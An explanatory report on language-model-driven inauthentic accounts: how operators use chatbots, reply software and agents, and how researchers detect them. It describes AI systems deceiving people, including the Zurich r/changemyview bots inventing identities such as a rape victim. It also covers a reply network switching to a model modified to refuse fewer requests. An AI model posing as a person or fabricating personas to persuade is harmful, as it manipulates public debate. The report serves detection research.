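# Inauthentic accounts run with language models: how they post, how they are detected, and what their removal looks like from outside

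## What counts as an inauthentic account

An inauthentic account is an account on a social platform or forum that misleads other people about who runs it, or about whether a person runs it. Moore (2023), in *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty*, traces such accounts to Friendster, a social network founded in 2003, which had invented users called "Fakesters" from the start. Developers were publishing code for automated Twitter accounts within four days of the platform's launch in 2006. An operator is a person or organisation that controls one or more inauthentic accounts. For most of this history, operators who wanted convincing posts had to write them or pay somebody else to.

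A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a new and fluent post on almost any subject for very little money. An LLM-driven account posts text written by such a model, whether software or a person publishes it, and many of these accounts don't deceive anyone.

### Bots, false names, machine text and coordination

People tend to call any account they distrust a "bot", which mixes up four separate questions: whether software operates the account, whether its stated identity is false, whether a machine writes its text, and whether it coordinates with other accounts. Any one of these can be true of an account without the others.

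In the strict sense, a bot is an account run wholly or mostly by software. X (formerly Twitter) explicitly allows bots such as one that posts New York's forecast every morning. Its developer guidance gives @WeatherNYC, @WeatherLA and earthquake alerts as examples of acceptable automation. The owner must switch on an "Automated" label, state in the profile who operates the bot, and link it to an account that a human manages. Reddit adopted a similar scheme on 31 March 2026, with an [App] label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the label means "you're interacting with a machine, not a person", in remarks quoted by Social Media Today.

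Researchers have not always separated automation from deceit either. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected definitions from earlier academic work and found that many define bots as malicious. One from 2018 reads "malicious automated agents", and one from 2016 covers only accounts that hide their artificial nature, while one from 2022 requires only that software control the account. Their own definition covers any automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms and dissolves relationships, whether it does good or harm.

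The definition affects how many accounts are counted as inauthentic. For years Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its users, while Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 9–15% of active English-speaking accounts were likely bots. The two figures measure different things, since a labelled weather bot would count toward Varol's total but not Twitter's. Moore treats the second figure as a challenge to the first, which it may still be.

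Platforms differ on whether a person may post by hand under an invented name. X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy states that "you are not required to display your real identity on your profile", and it lets one person keep up to ten accounts, including pseudonymous ones, as long as they serve different purposes. Facebook's terms, as Moore describes them, require the name a person uses in everyday life, while Instagram, which has the same owner, does not. A novelist who posts under a pen name therefore breaks the rules only on Facebook. Yet readers of a pseudonymous account know that a person has chosen the handle, and they haven't been misled about anything they relied on. That changes when the person uses the invented identity to persuade them, for example by making up a profession or a home town. X bans "manufactured identities to engage in disruptive or deceptive behavior", a rule that depends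 on what the account does and takes a good deal of judgement to apply.

Moore counts an account as authentic only if its named or pseudonymous owner runs it by hand. Bots, hand-run accounts with a concealed owner ("sybils") and the surviving profiles of dead people ("digital ghosts") are therefore all inauthentic. He says that many of these do no harm. Because his definition includes a dead relative's page, it does not separate deceptive accounts from others.

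Machine-written text does not prove that an account is inauthentic, although it is the property most often mistaken for proof. For example, an account someone has held for ten years is still genuine if they write in a second language, ask a chatbot to tidy a comment, read the result and post it. Using AI to write posts does not break Reddit's sitewide policies, although individual forums may forbid it, according to PoweredByAI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new ‘human verification’ requirements* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch story. X regulates how the text is posted. Under its *Automation rules* (2026), any bot that uses AI to answer people "requires prior written and explicit approval from X", but a person who pastes the same model's sentence into the reply box needs no approval.

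Finally, coordination is a normal part of politics. Members of a cycling group who agree to post on the same evening about a dangerous junction are coordinating, and X expressly allows people to work together in support of a cause. Even coordinated bots can operate openly. *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots* (Ng and Carley, 2025) gives the example of the Australian broadcaster 7News, whose regional accounts automatically repost the parent account's stories in step with each other. Readers can tell from the accounts' names who runs them.

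In coordinated inauthentic behaviour, several accounts work together while hiding that they are linked or who runs them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines the term more narrowly. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy reserves it for "particularly sophisticated" cases of inauthentic behaviour that depend on false identities and in which the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look genuine. The policy defines inauthentic behaviour as deception by a network of accounts, Pages or Groups under common control, so a single fake profile does not qualify, however elaborate.

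An older wording of the same policy also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has since dropped that condition, probably in the simplification of these rules announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). A network that faked public enthusiasm for a shampoo could now count, though it would not have under the older wording. Meta's counts of such networks before and after the change therefore cover different categories under the same name.

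### Who runs them, and why

Most motives for running inauthentic accounts are commercial, and fraud is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network operating from Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators typed some requests into ChatGPT by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot, so the scheme was only partly automated. Meta took down 10.9 million scam-linked accounts in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers fraud in a separate chapter from coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

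Other operators sell followers, likes and comments to customers who may be influencers, shops or election candidates. The sellers need not care what the accounts promote. In 2019, researchers working with NATO's strategic communications centre found a market in ready-made accounts, some stolen and some created for sale. They told Moore that the market's openness struck them as much as its size. X bans trading accounts and paying for likes, replies or views. TikTok (2024) forbids "selling followers or likes".

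Promotion for a client can also take the form of conversation. Moore recounts how staff at Mhoch3, an Austrian public relations agency, posted 80,000 to 100,000 comments a year under false identities on behalf of institutional clients, including state-owned rail and bus companies. They used no bots, and the case came to light in 2014, long before a language model could have written the comments. Accounts can therefore be inauthentic without any automation. A language model makes such work cheaper, because the agency had to pay people to write the comments.

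Some operators want the audience for its own sake. On X, the "Reply Guy" strategy meant using software to post replies in bulk under other people's posts and earning income from the attention. X restricted this in February 2026 by blocking automated replies unless the original author mentions or quotes the account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Operators can also put an established account to a new use. Ng and Carley cite accounts that began by posting about food and later called for violent action during a 2021 flare-up between India and Pakistan over Kashmir.

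Covert political influence attracts far more attention from researchers and journalists than any of this. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a group of ChatGPT users who invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes a cluster of accounts of Russian origin that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. It is hard to establish how much inauthentic activity is political. Moore cites a study by Bence Kollanyi of thousands of openly published Twitter bot programs, of which only 1% referred directly to politics. People running covert campaigns have little reason to publish their code, so that figure must understate their share, but it does suggest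 that most automation has nothing to do with elections. Moore also describes a network of more than 350,000 Twitter bots that posted random quotations from Star Wars novels.

Researchers run inauthentic accounts too. In April 2025 The Washington Post (2025) reported that a team had used AI bots to run 13 accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. One of the accounts claimed to be a rape victim. Logan MacGregor, a volunteer moderator there, told the Post that he felt violated, and that he had joined because the forum was "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". The accounts were meant for research and nobody lost money, but they were still inauthentic, because the definition depends on what other users were led to believe, not on the operator's motive.

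### Who can see what

The platform has the most information about its accounts, including registration details, when and where each account signs in, and private messages, none of which appear on a public page. Automated systems make most of the quick decisions, and staff take the harder ones. On Bluesky, a smaller network of about 41 million users, software catches spam in real time and people review every appeal, according to its *2025 Transparency Report* (2026). Users also report what they see, though they sort it into categories only roughly. Of the reports Bluesky received in 2025, 2.49 million concerned spam, about 63,000 concerned bot accounts and about 15,000 concerned impersonation. The last two numbers are probably low because Bluesky introduced its finer reporting categories only during that year.

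A platform does not know how many of its accounts are inauthentic. Facebook has told investors year after year that its estimate of duplicate and false accounts rests on a "limited sample of accounts" and on "significant judgment".

Volunteer moderators have much less evidence to work with. On Reddit, they write and enforce the rules of their own forums and do most of the moderation there without the company's involvement, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)* (2024), a filing in California. Reddit's employees, called admins, enforce the sitewide policy. A volunteer can see what an account does in one forum and whatever it shows publicly elsewhere, but not its sign-in records. When 13 accounts argue in the same forum, a moderator has no direct way to check whether one team runs them all.

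Outside researchers can see little beyond public pages. A dormant account, one that exists but doesn't post, is "essentially invisible" to them, as Moore puts it. Their research has also focused on Twitter, because its data were the easiest to get. Of the 333 relevant studies from 2009 to 2020 that Moore found, 77% dealt wholly or mainly with Twitter, and only 15 studies dealt with Facebook or Instagram.

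Outside researchers cannot see a platform's reasons for its moderation decisions. In November 2023 Meta publicly named 90 accounts on X that it tied to operations in China, Russia and Iran. By mid-February X had removed four of them. It suspended 81 more about twelve days after a Washington Post article on the delay, and five were still active in late April. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* (2024) traced all of this from public pages and found 21 further accounts that seemed to belong to the Chinese network. It could not establish whether X had doubted Meta's findings, failed to confirm them, or quietly taken some other measure. Bluesky is the exception because it makes moderation actions public by design, which allowed *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Badhuf and colleagues, 2026) to study them at scale.

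Companies that supply language models can see parts of an operation that platforms cannot. In OpenAI's June 2026 case, the operators asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which showed OpenAI how they organised the operation and what they did to stay hidden. But OpenAI can see only the people who use its own services, and it sees how they prepare posts more clearly than how those posts are received.

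None of these parties has a master list of genuine accounts, so every detection method is probabilistic. The base rate is the share of all examined accounts that are inauthentic. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are inauthentic. A false positive is a flagged account that is genuine. When the base rate is low, even a detector that seldom errs can flag more genuine accounts than inauthentic ones.

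## How a language model runs an account

A single reply from an LLM-driven account involves several jobs: choosing a post to answer, telling the model what to write and in whose voice, generating the text, perhaps checking it, publishing it, and dealing with any response. The language model generates the text, and the operator can give the other jobs to a person, to ordinary software, or to an agent, meaning a language model that has access to tools and accounts and chooses its own next step.

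Operators use language models to run accounts in three main ways. In the simplest, a person asks a chatbot for a batch of comments and pastes them into accounts. In an automatic reply system, software finds posts, sends each one to a model and publishes the result, following rules the operator set in advance. An agent also decides when to post and which posts to answer. Real operations often fall between these. In the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview, which is unusually well documented, software handled almost every step, but a person approved each comment.

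### The steps in the Zurich experiment

Users of r/changemyview award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The Zurich researchers wanted to know how often a language model could earn one, and they described their system in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract they circulated anonymously.

To choose posts, a model with web access first read new ones and discarded any that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because at least one of the writing models knew nothing later. Little other selection was necessary, since everyone who posts an opinion on the forum is asking for counter-arguments. Operators elsewhere have to find a way into conversations. For example, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that Russian operators promoting the International Burke Institute replied to real users of the newsletter platform Substack on a range of topics, typically adding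 a request to follow the institute's channel.

Software then assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the writing model got only the post's title and text. In the "personalization" condition, it also got guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" condition used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas. Alpert and Adams (2025) report in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* that the researchers also told the models, falsely, that the users had consented to the study.

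For each post the system generated 16 candidate replies. Another language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament to choose one. Generating extra drafts with a language model costs very little, whereas a human writer would be unlikely to write 16 replies and discard 15.

A researcher then reviewed each winning comment by hand before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful, according to the researchers' note to the forum's moderators, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers evidently did not check whether the comments were true. One account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They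 Go?*, found that about 43% of the comments released afterwards contained a first-person claim to some identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. They labelled the comments with a language model and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its labels. The release does not record which experimental condition produced each comment, so it is impossible to tell whether guesses about the poster prompted the invented identities.

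Finally, software posted the comment after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The published description of the system includes no step for answering people who replied. The accounts seem to have rarely returned to a thread, since the released archive holds 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads.

Tailoring replies to the poster made little difference. Comments that used the personal profile won a delta 18% of the time, and comments based on the post alone won one 17% of the time, a gap well inside the margin of error. Comments from the model trained on earlier winners won one only 9% of the time. The researchers put the human rate at about 3%, but the comparison with humans is much weaker. They discarded more than half of the posts (478 of 1,061 remained) because users had since deleted them, and Alpert and Adams object that the researchers did nothing to rule out other bots among the users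 awarding deltas. The comparison between the types of AI comment is more reliable because it rests on random assignment, and it suggests that a model can write a persuasive reply mostly from the post itself.

Published counts of the accounts and comments differ. Alpert and Adams report that the researchers disclosed 34 accounts, of which Reddit caught 21, so the 13 accounts that The Washington Post counted were the ones Reddit missed. The abstract, which the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running, mentions 1,061 posts with a comment from them. Jaidka and Ahmed report that the archive Reddit allowed the moderators to release has 1,532 comments by 33 accounts, while The Decoder gives a total of 1,783 comments. Since only one of the 34 accounts is missing from the archive, at least 20 of the 21 that Reddit caught must have written a comment, though other users may not have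 seen it.

The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after finishing data collection. In Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, the volunteer moderator Logan MacGregor said that he found the message early that morning and that the moderators first asked whether it was real. They obtained the list of accounts, checked it, complained to the university and told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned all the accounts. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers dropped their plans to publish.

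According to the abstract, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. But MacGregor, who was not a moderator at the time, had noticed one of the accounts and suspected a foreign disinformation campaign. When its comments didn't fit that theory, he decided it was a bot, but he didn't report it. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that nobody noticed.

### Batches of text from a chatbot

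Most of the operations that OpenAI described in 2026 were less automated. The operators in the case that OpenAI called Operation Fish Food in its February report had links to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. They usually prompted ChatGPT in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English or Spanish, some of which appeared under Rybar's own name. The main user also asked for batches of short English comments, and OpenAI's investigators found exact matches on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. The investigators could not confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to those accounts, which sometimes also posted other material. The simplest explanation is that a person pasted it in, but a supplier or software could have passed it along.

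At least once, a single prompt produced seven tweets. The investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and the least-viewed had 57. In late January 2026, the account that posted the most-viewed tweet had more than 600,000 followers, and the account that posted the least-viewed had 827. The same user had generated both tweets with the same model and prompt, so these could not explain the gap in views. OpenAI concluded that follower count was the more likely cause.

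That reasoning is sound, but the evidence is only six tweets, and their wording differed, so some of the gap may come from the texts themselves. The comparison does show that fluent machine-written text will not by itself bring an audience to an account that lacks one. It included no human-written tweets, so it cannot show whether a person would have done better or worse.

On Telegram, the same operation used a low-effort substitute for following up. Four accounts posted four texts from one batch, and two of the posts quoted the other two. A reader would have seen accounts responding to one another, though all the text came from one ChatGPT user.

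Pasting text into many accounts takes labour, and the operators organised it like office work. Another campaign in the February report defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. A ChatGPT user in Pakistan, whose work OpenAI connected to a for-hire business, asked for help carrying out written instructions from the people running the campaign. Each fake account was to post 20 times a day, and the worker was to send daily progress reports. Most of the comments appeared under articles the operation had generated, so nobody had to look for articles to comment on. In a third campaign, aimed at African audiences, a manager reviewed draft articles, and the user passed on the manager's edits and detailed feedback.

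Some operators want software to take over more of the work that people have done in running accounts. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, described two groups of users in China. One asked ChatGPT for fixed numbers of short comments in a colloquial tone. The other asked for code to log in to accounts and manage interactions on several platforms, though the request doesn't prove that anyone ran the code.

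### Software that replies automatically

The clearest published example of an automatic reply system dates from the 2024 American election. *Digital Yard Signs*, by Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University, identified at least 686 accounts on X that had published more than 130,000 posts. The paper's summary dates the start of the network to March 2024, but the first post in its data is from 23 January. The accounts mostly supported Republican candidates, and in two Republican primaries they backed one candidate against another.

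The accounts posted only replies. They had an average of 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake, so almost nobody would have seen an ordinary post. A reply appears under someone else's post, where some of the people reading that thread see it, and the typical reply got several dozen views. By mid-September the network had collected only 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one for every 23 posts. But several dozen views for each of 130,000 posts adds up to several million views, at least some of which must have come from real people. Linvill and Warren compare the replies to yard signs, which people see in passing and which make a candidate look popular, but this motive is their inference because the operator remains unknown.

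The accounts seem to have chosen which posts to reply to by subject. They replied to posts about particular races, such as Senator Tammy Baldwin's campaign in Wisconsin, and took up whatever issue each post raised. Many other replies were about football, hockey, basketball or baseball, probably to make the accounts look like ordinary users. Each account had a first and last name, a profile picture and sometimes a short biography such as "Girl Mom :)". Linvill and Warren thought that a person had made some of these choices, because many of the banner images went well with the profile pictures.

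Some accounts posted parts of their instructions by mistake. These fragments show that the software gave the model a political side or a sports subject, sometimes with a length limit or a list of things to leave out. A person probably did not check the posts before they went out, since a reviewer would presumably have deleted the fragments. The network used an OpenAI model at first and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, an open model modified to refuse fewer requests. The accounts never answered replies, which would have made the system simpler to build.

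A platform's spam filter can also keep a published post from being seen. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a system that fact-checks YouTube videos and comments on them from an account openly declared as AI. YouTube's moderation filtered out many of its first comments. The developers suspected that the cause was the links in the comments or the admission that an AI had written them. Later comments got through and drew some likes and discussion, though one viewer replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis.

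### Agents that decide when to post

An agent running its own account has to remember its persona and what it has already said. According to *IO Factory* (2026), language models can now connect to memory, tools and platform accounts, so a group of agents can keep stable identities and pursue one campaign while each account writes in a different voice and joins in at a different time. The paper's evidence comes from a simulation in which the operators' accounts post on an artificial platform and simulated civilians react.

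Moltbook, a network for AI agents that resembles Reddit, comes closer to a real-world test. It opened in late January 2026 and claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). Most of its members are personal agents that keep running in the background. But much of the activity that looked independent came from one person, who controlled four accounts that posted 32.4% of some 406,000 comments, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). That person probably used a range of prompt templates rather than writing the comments by hand.

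It is hard to tell from outside which arrangement an operator uses. If an account replies 25 minutes after a post appears, an agent may have chosen that moment, a random delay may have ended, as in the Zurich system, or a person may have replied by hand. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) therefore recommends treating autonomy as a matter of degree and asking how people and software divide the work. Useful signs would include human editing of machine-written messages and changes in who does what after a platform takes action. This is a research proposal that has not yet been tested. In the Zurich and Clemson cases, people still set the targets or approved the text, and software did the posting.

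### Slower posting and idle hours

In *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, Two Six Technologies compared accounts on X that covertly spread pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Over that period, the accounts halved their posting volume and left longer gaps between posts. More of the pro-Russian accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, which the company's analysts interpret as an imitation of human sleep.

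Two other explanations fit the same pattern. X may have removed the fastest accounts, leaving the slower ones to be counted. Or people may be running more of the accounts themselves, in which case the quiet hours are when those people sleep. The analysts identified the accounts with machine-learning models that had an average precision of 86% and found 83% of the target accounts, so they counted some genuine accounts and missed some inauthentic ones. They also left out accounts meant to spread only a single narrative, which may behave quite differently.

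Slow posting is not entirely new, either. The 130,000 posts in the Clemson network come to about 190 per account, probably one or two a day over the time each account existed. The network reached that volume by using many accounts, so none of them needed to post suspiciously fast.

### What the model changes

The most obvious change is that writing posts costs less. In about eight months, the network that Linvill and Warren found published more posts than the paid staff of Mhoch3, the Austrian agency, wrote in a year. Linvill and Warren give no budget, but they think the network was probably cheap compared with the human "troll farms" of the 2016 and 2020 elections. Running accounts can still take a lot of staff. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement mentioned 300 operators in one province in a status report. ChatGPT had refused to help this user with a campaign against Japan's prime minister.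 OpenAI could not verify everything the user claimed.

Language models also make it easier for operators to vary the text instead of copying one message across many accounts. On Moltbook, comments from the four accounts that one person controlled resembled each other less than a typical author's comments did. Their average similarity score was 0.157, compared with 0.258 for a typical author, on a scale where 1 means identical. Identical wording is therefore a less reliable sign that one person runs several accounts.

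Operators can also work in languages they don't write well. The people behind the International Burke Institute prompted ChatGPT in Russian, mostly asked for English, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The institute's website, which they did not write with ChatGPT, was clumsier. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light that a German or English writer would be unlikely to choose. Pro-Russian accounts on X used a median of six languages in 2026, up from two in 2024. Two Six Technologies attributes the increase to AI translation, probably correctly.

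Older reply bots could look for a keyword and paste in a prepared line, but a language model can respond to the poster's argument, whether the subject is teachers' pay or a hockey game. This makes it practical to reply to many strangers, which gives an account with no followers a small audience.

### What the model does not change

Well-written posts may still go unread. The Chinese user's unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. Two Six Technologies found that the typical covert account got one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. It also found, on average, 15 pro-Russian accounts per year that had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 responses per post. Some of those responses came from other inauthentic accounts, but many were genuine.

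A machine's reply may get less engagement than a person's, even in a busy conversation. *@GrokSet* (2026) compares replies by Grok, X's openly declared AI account, with human replies in the same threads. Grok's replies received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. People may ignore Grok because they know it is an AI, so the gap could be smaller for an account posing as a person.

A language model cannot change where an account connects from. A device's network address gives the platform its rough location. The campaign defending Rudnev ran Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and used ChatGPT for the Argentine Spanish, but Facebook's public information about one of those Pages, El Horizonte, listed administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Operators can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, but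 they have to obtain one separately, as they did before language models. Operators in Russia and China also used VPNs to reach ChatGPT itself.

A model does not supply the accounts either. One Facebook Page in the African campaign, "Kenya Watchtower", was previously called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators got it from a supplier with no connection to politics. The Chinese operators in the June report included backup accounts in their plans. Two Six Technologies found no major increase in the number of covert accounts on X between 2024 and 2026, with between 5,000 and 11,000 active on each side. Operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns instead of creating new ones.

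## Why many bot accounts post once and go silent

People who think they have met a bot often say that the account posted one comment, answered nobody and disappeared. Yet Two Six Technologies found that covert operators on X were reusing old accounts for new campaigns. These observations seem to conflict partly because a reader usually sees very little of what an account does. At least six different histories can look like a single post, and further searching can sometimes distinguish them.

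| What happened | What an outsider might find |
|---|---|
| The platform suspended the account soon after its first post | A suspension notice where the profile used to be |
| The operator planned to use the account once | An open account with one post, and other accounts with the same habits |
| The operator rented the account for one job | Older posts on unrelated subjects, and perhaps more of them later |
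| The account is dormant between campaigns | A long silence, then new posts, often at the same time as other accounts |
| The platform, a moderator or the operator hid or deleted the other posts | A post count higher than the number of posts on show |
| The reader saw only one thread | Many replies by the same account in other threads |

A disposable account is one its operator expects to lose or abandon after one or a few posts. Its public page can look identical to a dormant account's until the dormant account posts again.

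### Genuine users who post once

Many real people also post once and leave. *One-Day Flies on StackOverflow* (Slag, de Waard and Bacchelli, 2015) reports that about half of users on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, contribute only once. *An Empirical Study on Neophytes of Stack Overflow* (Al Jobair, Mohammad and colleagues, 2022) cites that figure as 47% and adds that newcomers' posts disappear from the site more often than other people's. More of their questions also go unanswered, which would discourage anyone from asking another.

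Social networks show the same pattern. *Are 140 Characters Enough?* (2014) analysed more than 400 million tweets that over 15 million people wrote in 2009. A third of those people had no more than one tweet in the data, and 73% had ten or fewer. The data cover only about six months, so some of them must have tweeted at other times. *Linking the Dynamics of User Stance to the Structure of Online Discussions* (2021) found that 20% of the people who posted on the Reddit forum r/brexit between November 2015 and April 2019 wrote a single message, which opened a thread they never returned to. *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024) found that only 58% of Bluesky's roughly 4 million users at the time had ever posted.

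These counts probably include some bots, but bots could hardly make up half of Stack Overflow.

Software agents drop out quickly too, even when nobody is hiding them. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined 15,082 accounts on Moltbook, the network for AI agents, and found that 46.3% had posted or commented exactly once. Of the accounts that had written a post, 67.6% had written only one. The site was only weeks old, so some may have become active later. The most likely reason the others went silent is that their owners tried the site and lost interest.

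Many genuine accounts also post only once, so a single post is weak evidence that an account is inauthentic. Suppose that 50 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are inauthentic and all of them post only once. If half of the 950 genuine accounts do the same, 525 accounts have a single post, and fewer than one in ten of those is inauthentic.

### One comment in each thread

Some accounts that seem to post once are posting many replies. In May 2024 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found at least 39 accounts on X with empty timelines and no followers. DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets US audience on X to discredit Georgian protests* reports that each account posted about fifty replies, often several minutes apart, and nothing else. Their targets included a US congressman, news outlets and a sports meme account.

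Someone reading the replies to the sports account would have seen one odd comment about Georgian politics from a stranger. The stranger's profile would have added to the confusion, because its timeline was empty. DFRLab found the other replies by searching X for keywords that earlier, suspended accounts had used.

The University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview averaged about 46 comments each but rarely returned to a thread, so they would have seemed to post once and go silent. A bot that replies only when somebody uses a particular word can also comment once in a thread and never return.

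Hidden or deleted posts can also make a busy account look quiet. In August 2024 CeMAS, a German research centre that monitors disinformation, collected 104 German-language posts from suspected Russian accounts on X and reported them. Frühwirth and Smirnova (2024) write in *To be continued* that when the centre checked again on 24 September, in nine cases the post had gone but the account was still open and kept posting in several languages. X had marked another 22 accounts as "temporarily restricted". By 1 October X had suspended every account in the collection, so someone who looked only then would have missed these earlier stages.

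### The Doppelgänger campaign

Those suspected accounts and the 39 that DFRLab found appear to belong to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign that began in 2022. It is named for its imitations of news websites, such as those of *Der Spiegel* and *Le Parisien*. The European Union, France, the United States and Meta attribute it to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura. The campaign has used large language models to write fake news articles and some of the short posts that promote them, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany Targeted by the Pro-Russian Disinformation Campaign "Doppelgänger"* (2024). At least some of its accounts are therefore LLM-driven.

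*Fool Me Once* (Terroille, Lesser and colleagues, 2024) found 1,366 pro-Russian posts on X between 4 and 28 June 2024, each from a different account. This seems to confirm that such accounts post exactly once.

The count of one post per account covers only the sample, which came from a narrow search. *Fool me once*, Roussel's chapter on France, explains that the researchers looked for posts that contained a link and a picture or video, had more than 300 shares but fewer than 100 likes, and came from accounts with fewer than 100 followers. Very few genuine posts have that combination. The search would have missed anything the same accounts posted in May or July, any post without a link, and any post the campaign had not promoted. Roussel describes the accounts as making "just 2 or 3 tweets about political affairs" before going dormant.

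Many of the accounts had probably posted about other things before their single political post. *Mid-year Doppelgänger information operations in Europe and the US*, by the French security company HarfangLab, examined about 800 X accounts that spread the Doppelgänger campaign's links in the summer of 2024. They often presented themselves as cryptocurrency influencers, and their older posts seemed to come from cryptocurrency scams. HarfangLab concluded that the operators were either renting the bots from somebody else or running scams on the side. If they were renting, the political post may have been one job among many, and the account's owner may have gone back to cryptocurrency scams.

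No account appears twice among the 1,366 posts. If the operators had picked an account at random for each post from a pool of 50,000, there would probably have been about 19 repeats. With a pool of 500,000, there would probably have been about two, and finding none would not be surprising. So either the pool was very large or something, probably the operators' software, kept used accounts from posting again for a few weeks.

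### How 50,000 accounts made 1.8 million posts

The German Foreign Office's numbers look very different. Between mid-December 2023 and the end of January 2024, it identified more than 50,000 inauthentic accounts on X that had published over 1.8 million German-language posts, an average of about 36 per account in six weeks.

The campaign used two kinds of account. A content account published an original post, usually with a link to one of the fake news sites. Amplification accounts then shared that post in replies to strangers, such as politicians, football clubs and people wishing each other a nice weekend. Frühwirth and Smirnova report that the content accounts "usually fall dormant after posting", while the amplification accounts share several originals many times. They think the Foreign Office counted both kinds of account and counted each share as a separate post.

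The June search could find only content accounts, because the replies that amplified a post did not collect 300 shares. The Foreign Office counted replies as well. In June each original received over a thousand amplifying replies on average. If the ratio was similar in the winter, 1.8 million posts would include only about 1,800 originals. If each original came from its own account, about 1,800 accounts posted once and the remaining 48,000 or so averaged 37 posts each. Content accounts could therefore have posted once each even though the average across all accounts was 36 posts.

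Even the amplification accounts don't seem to have been active for long. The Foreign Office plotted the activity of 100 of them from midnight on 29 December 2023. They posted in a fixed order, each about every 43 minutes, or 33 times a day. At that rate, an account would reach the average of 37 posts in about 27 hours. So the average amplification account must have run for little more than a day in the six weeks, worked in short bursts, or posted a lot that the Foreign Office did not count, perhaps in other languages. The 39 accounts that DFRLab found posted about fifty replies each before X suspended them, which is also consistent with short periods of activity.

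This arrangement also hid some of the activity. DFRLab noticed that posts by single-use accounts had 1,000 or more reposts, but the list of reposts was empty. It suspected a fault on X, perhaps because of suspended accounts. Frühwirth and Smirnova offer the better explanation that sharing a post inside a reply raises the post's share count without adding the share to the list.

### Suspended, abandoned or waiting

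Neither count explains why the content accounts stopped posting. By early September 2024, X had suspended about half of the 1,366 accounts from June, according to Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices*. Suspension could explain why that half went silent, but not why the others did. Almost all of the others' posts stayed up for weeks after researchers had reported them, and those accounts could apparently have kept posting, so the operators probably stopped using them by choice.

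The evidence for early suspension is stronger for the following winter. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) counted 10,066 Doppelgänger posts, each with four captioned pictures, from 9,184 accounts on X between 12 December 2024 and 12 February 2025. There were 882 more posts than accounts, so at least 90% of the accounts posted exactly once in the sample. X suspended many of the accounts soon after they began posting, and the campaign kept replacing them. By 21 February, X had suspended 95% of the accounts.

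DFRLab also found 942 accounts that posted a single picture or video. They averaged 2.3 posts each, and X had suspended 73% of them by the same date. The group that stayed active longer had fewer suspensions, as expected if suspension cut the accounts short. But the operators ran the two groups differently, for example by pausing the second group at weekends, and that could also explain the gap. Without the time between each account's last post and its suspension, an outside observer weeks later can't tell whether an operator planned ten posts and lost the account after one, or planned one and abandoned the account before X suspended it.

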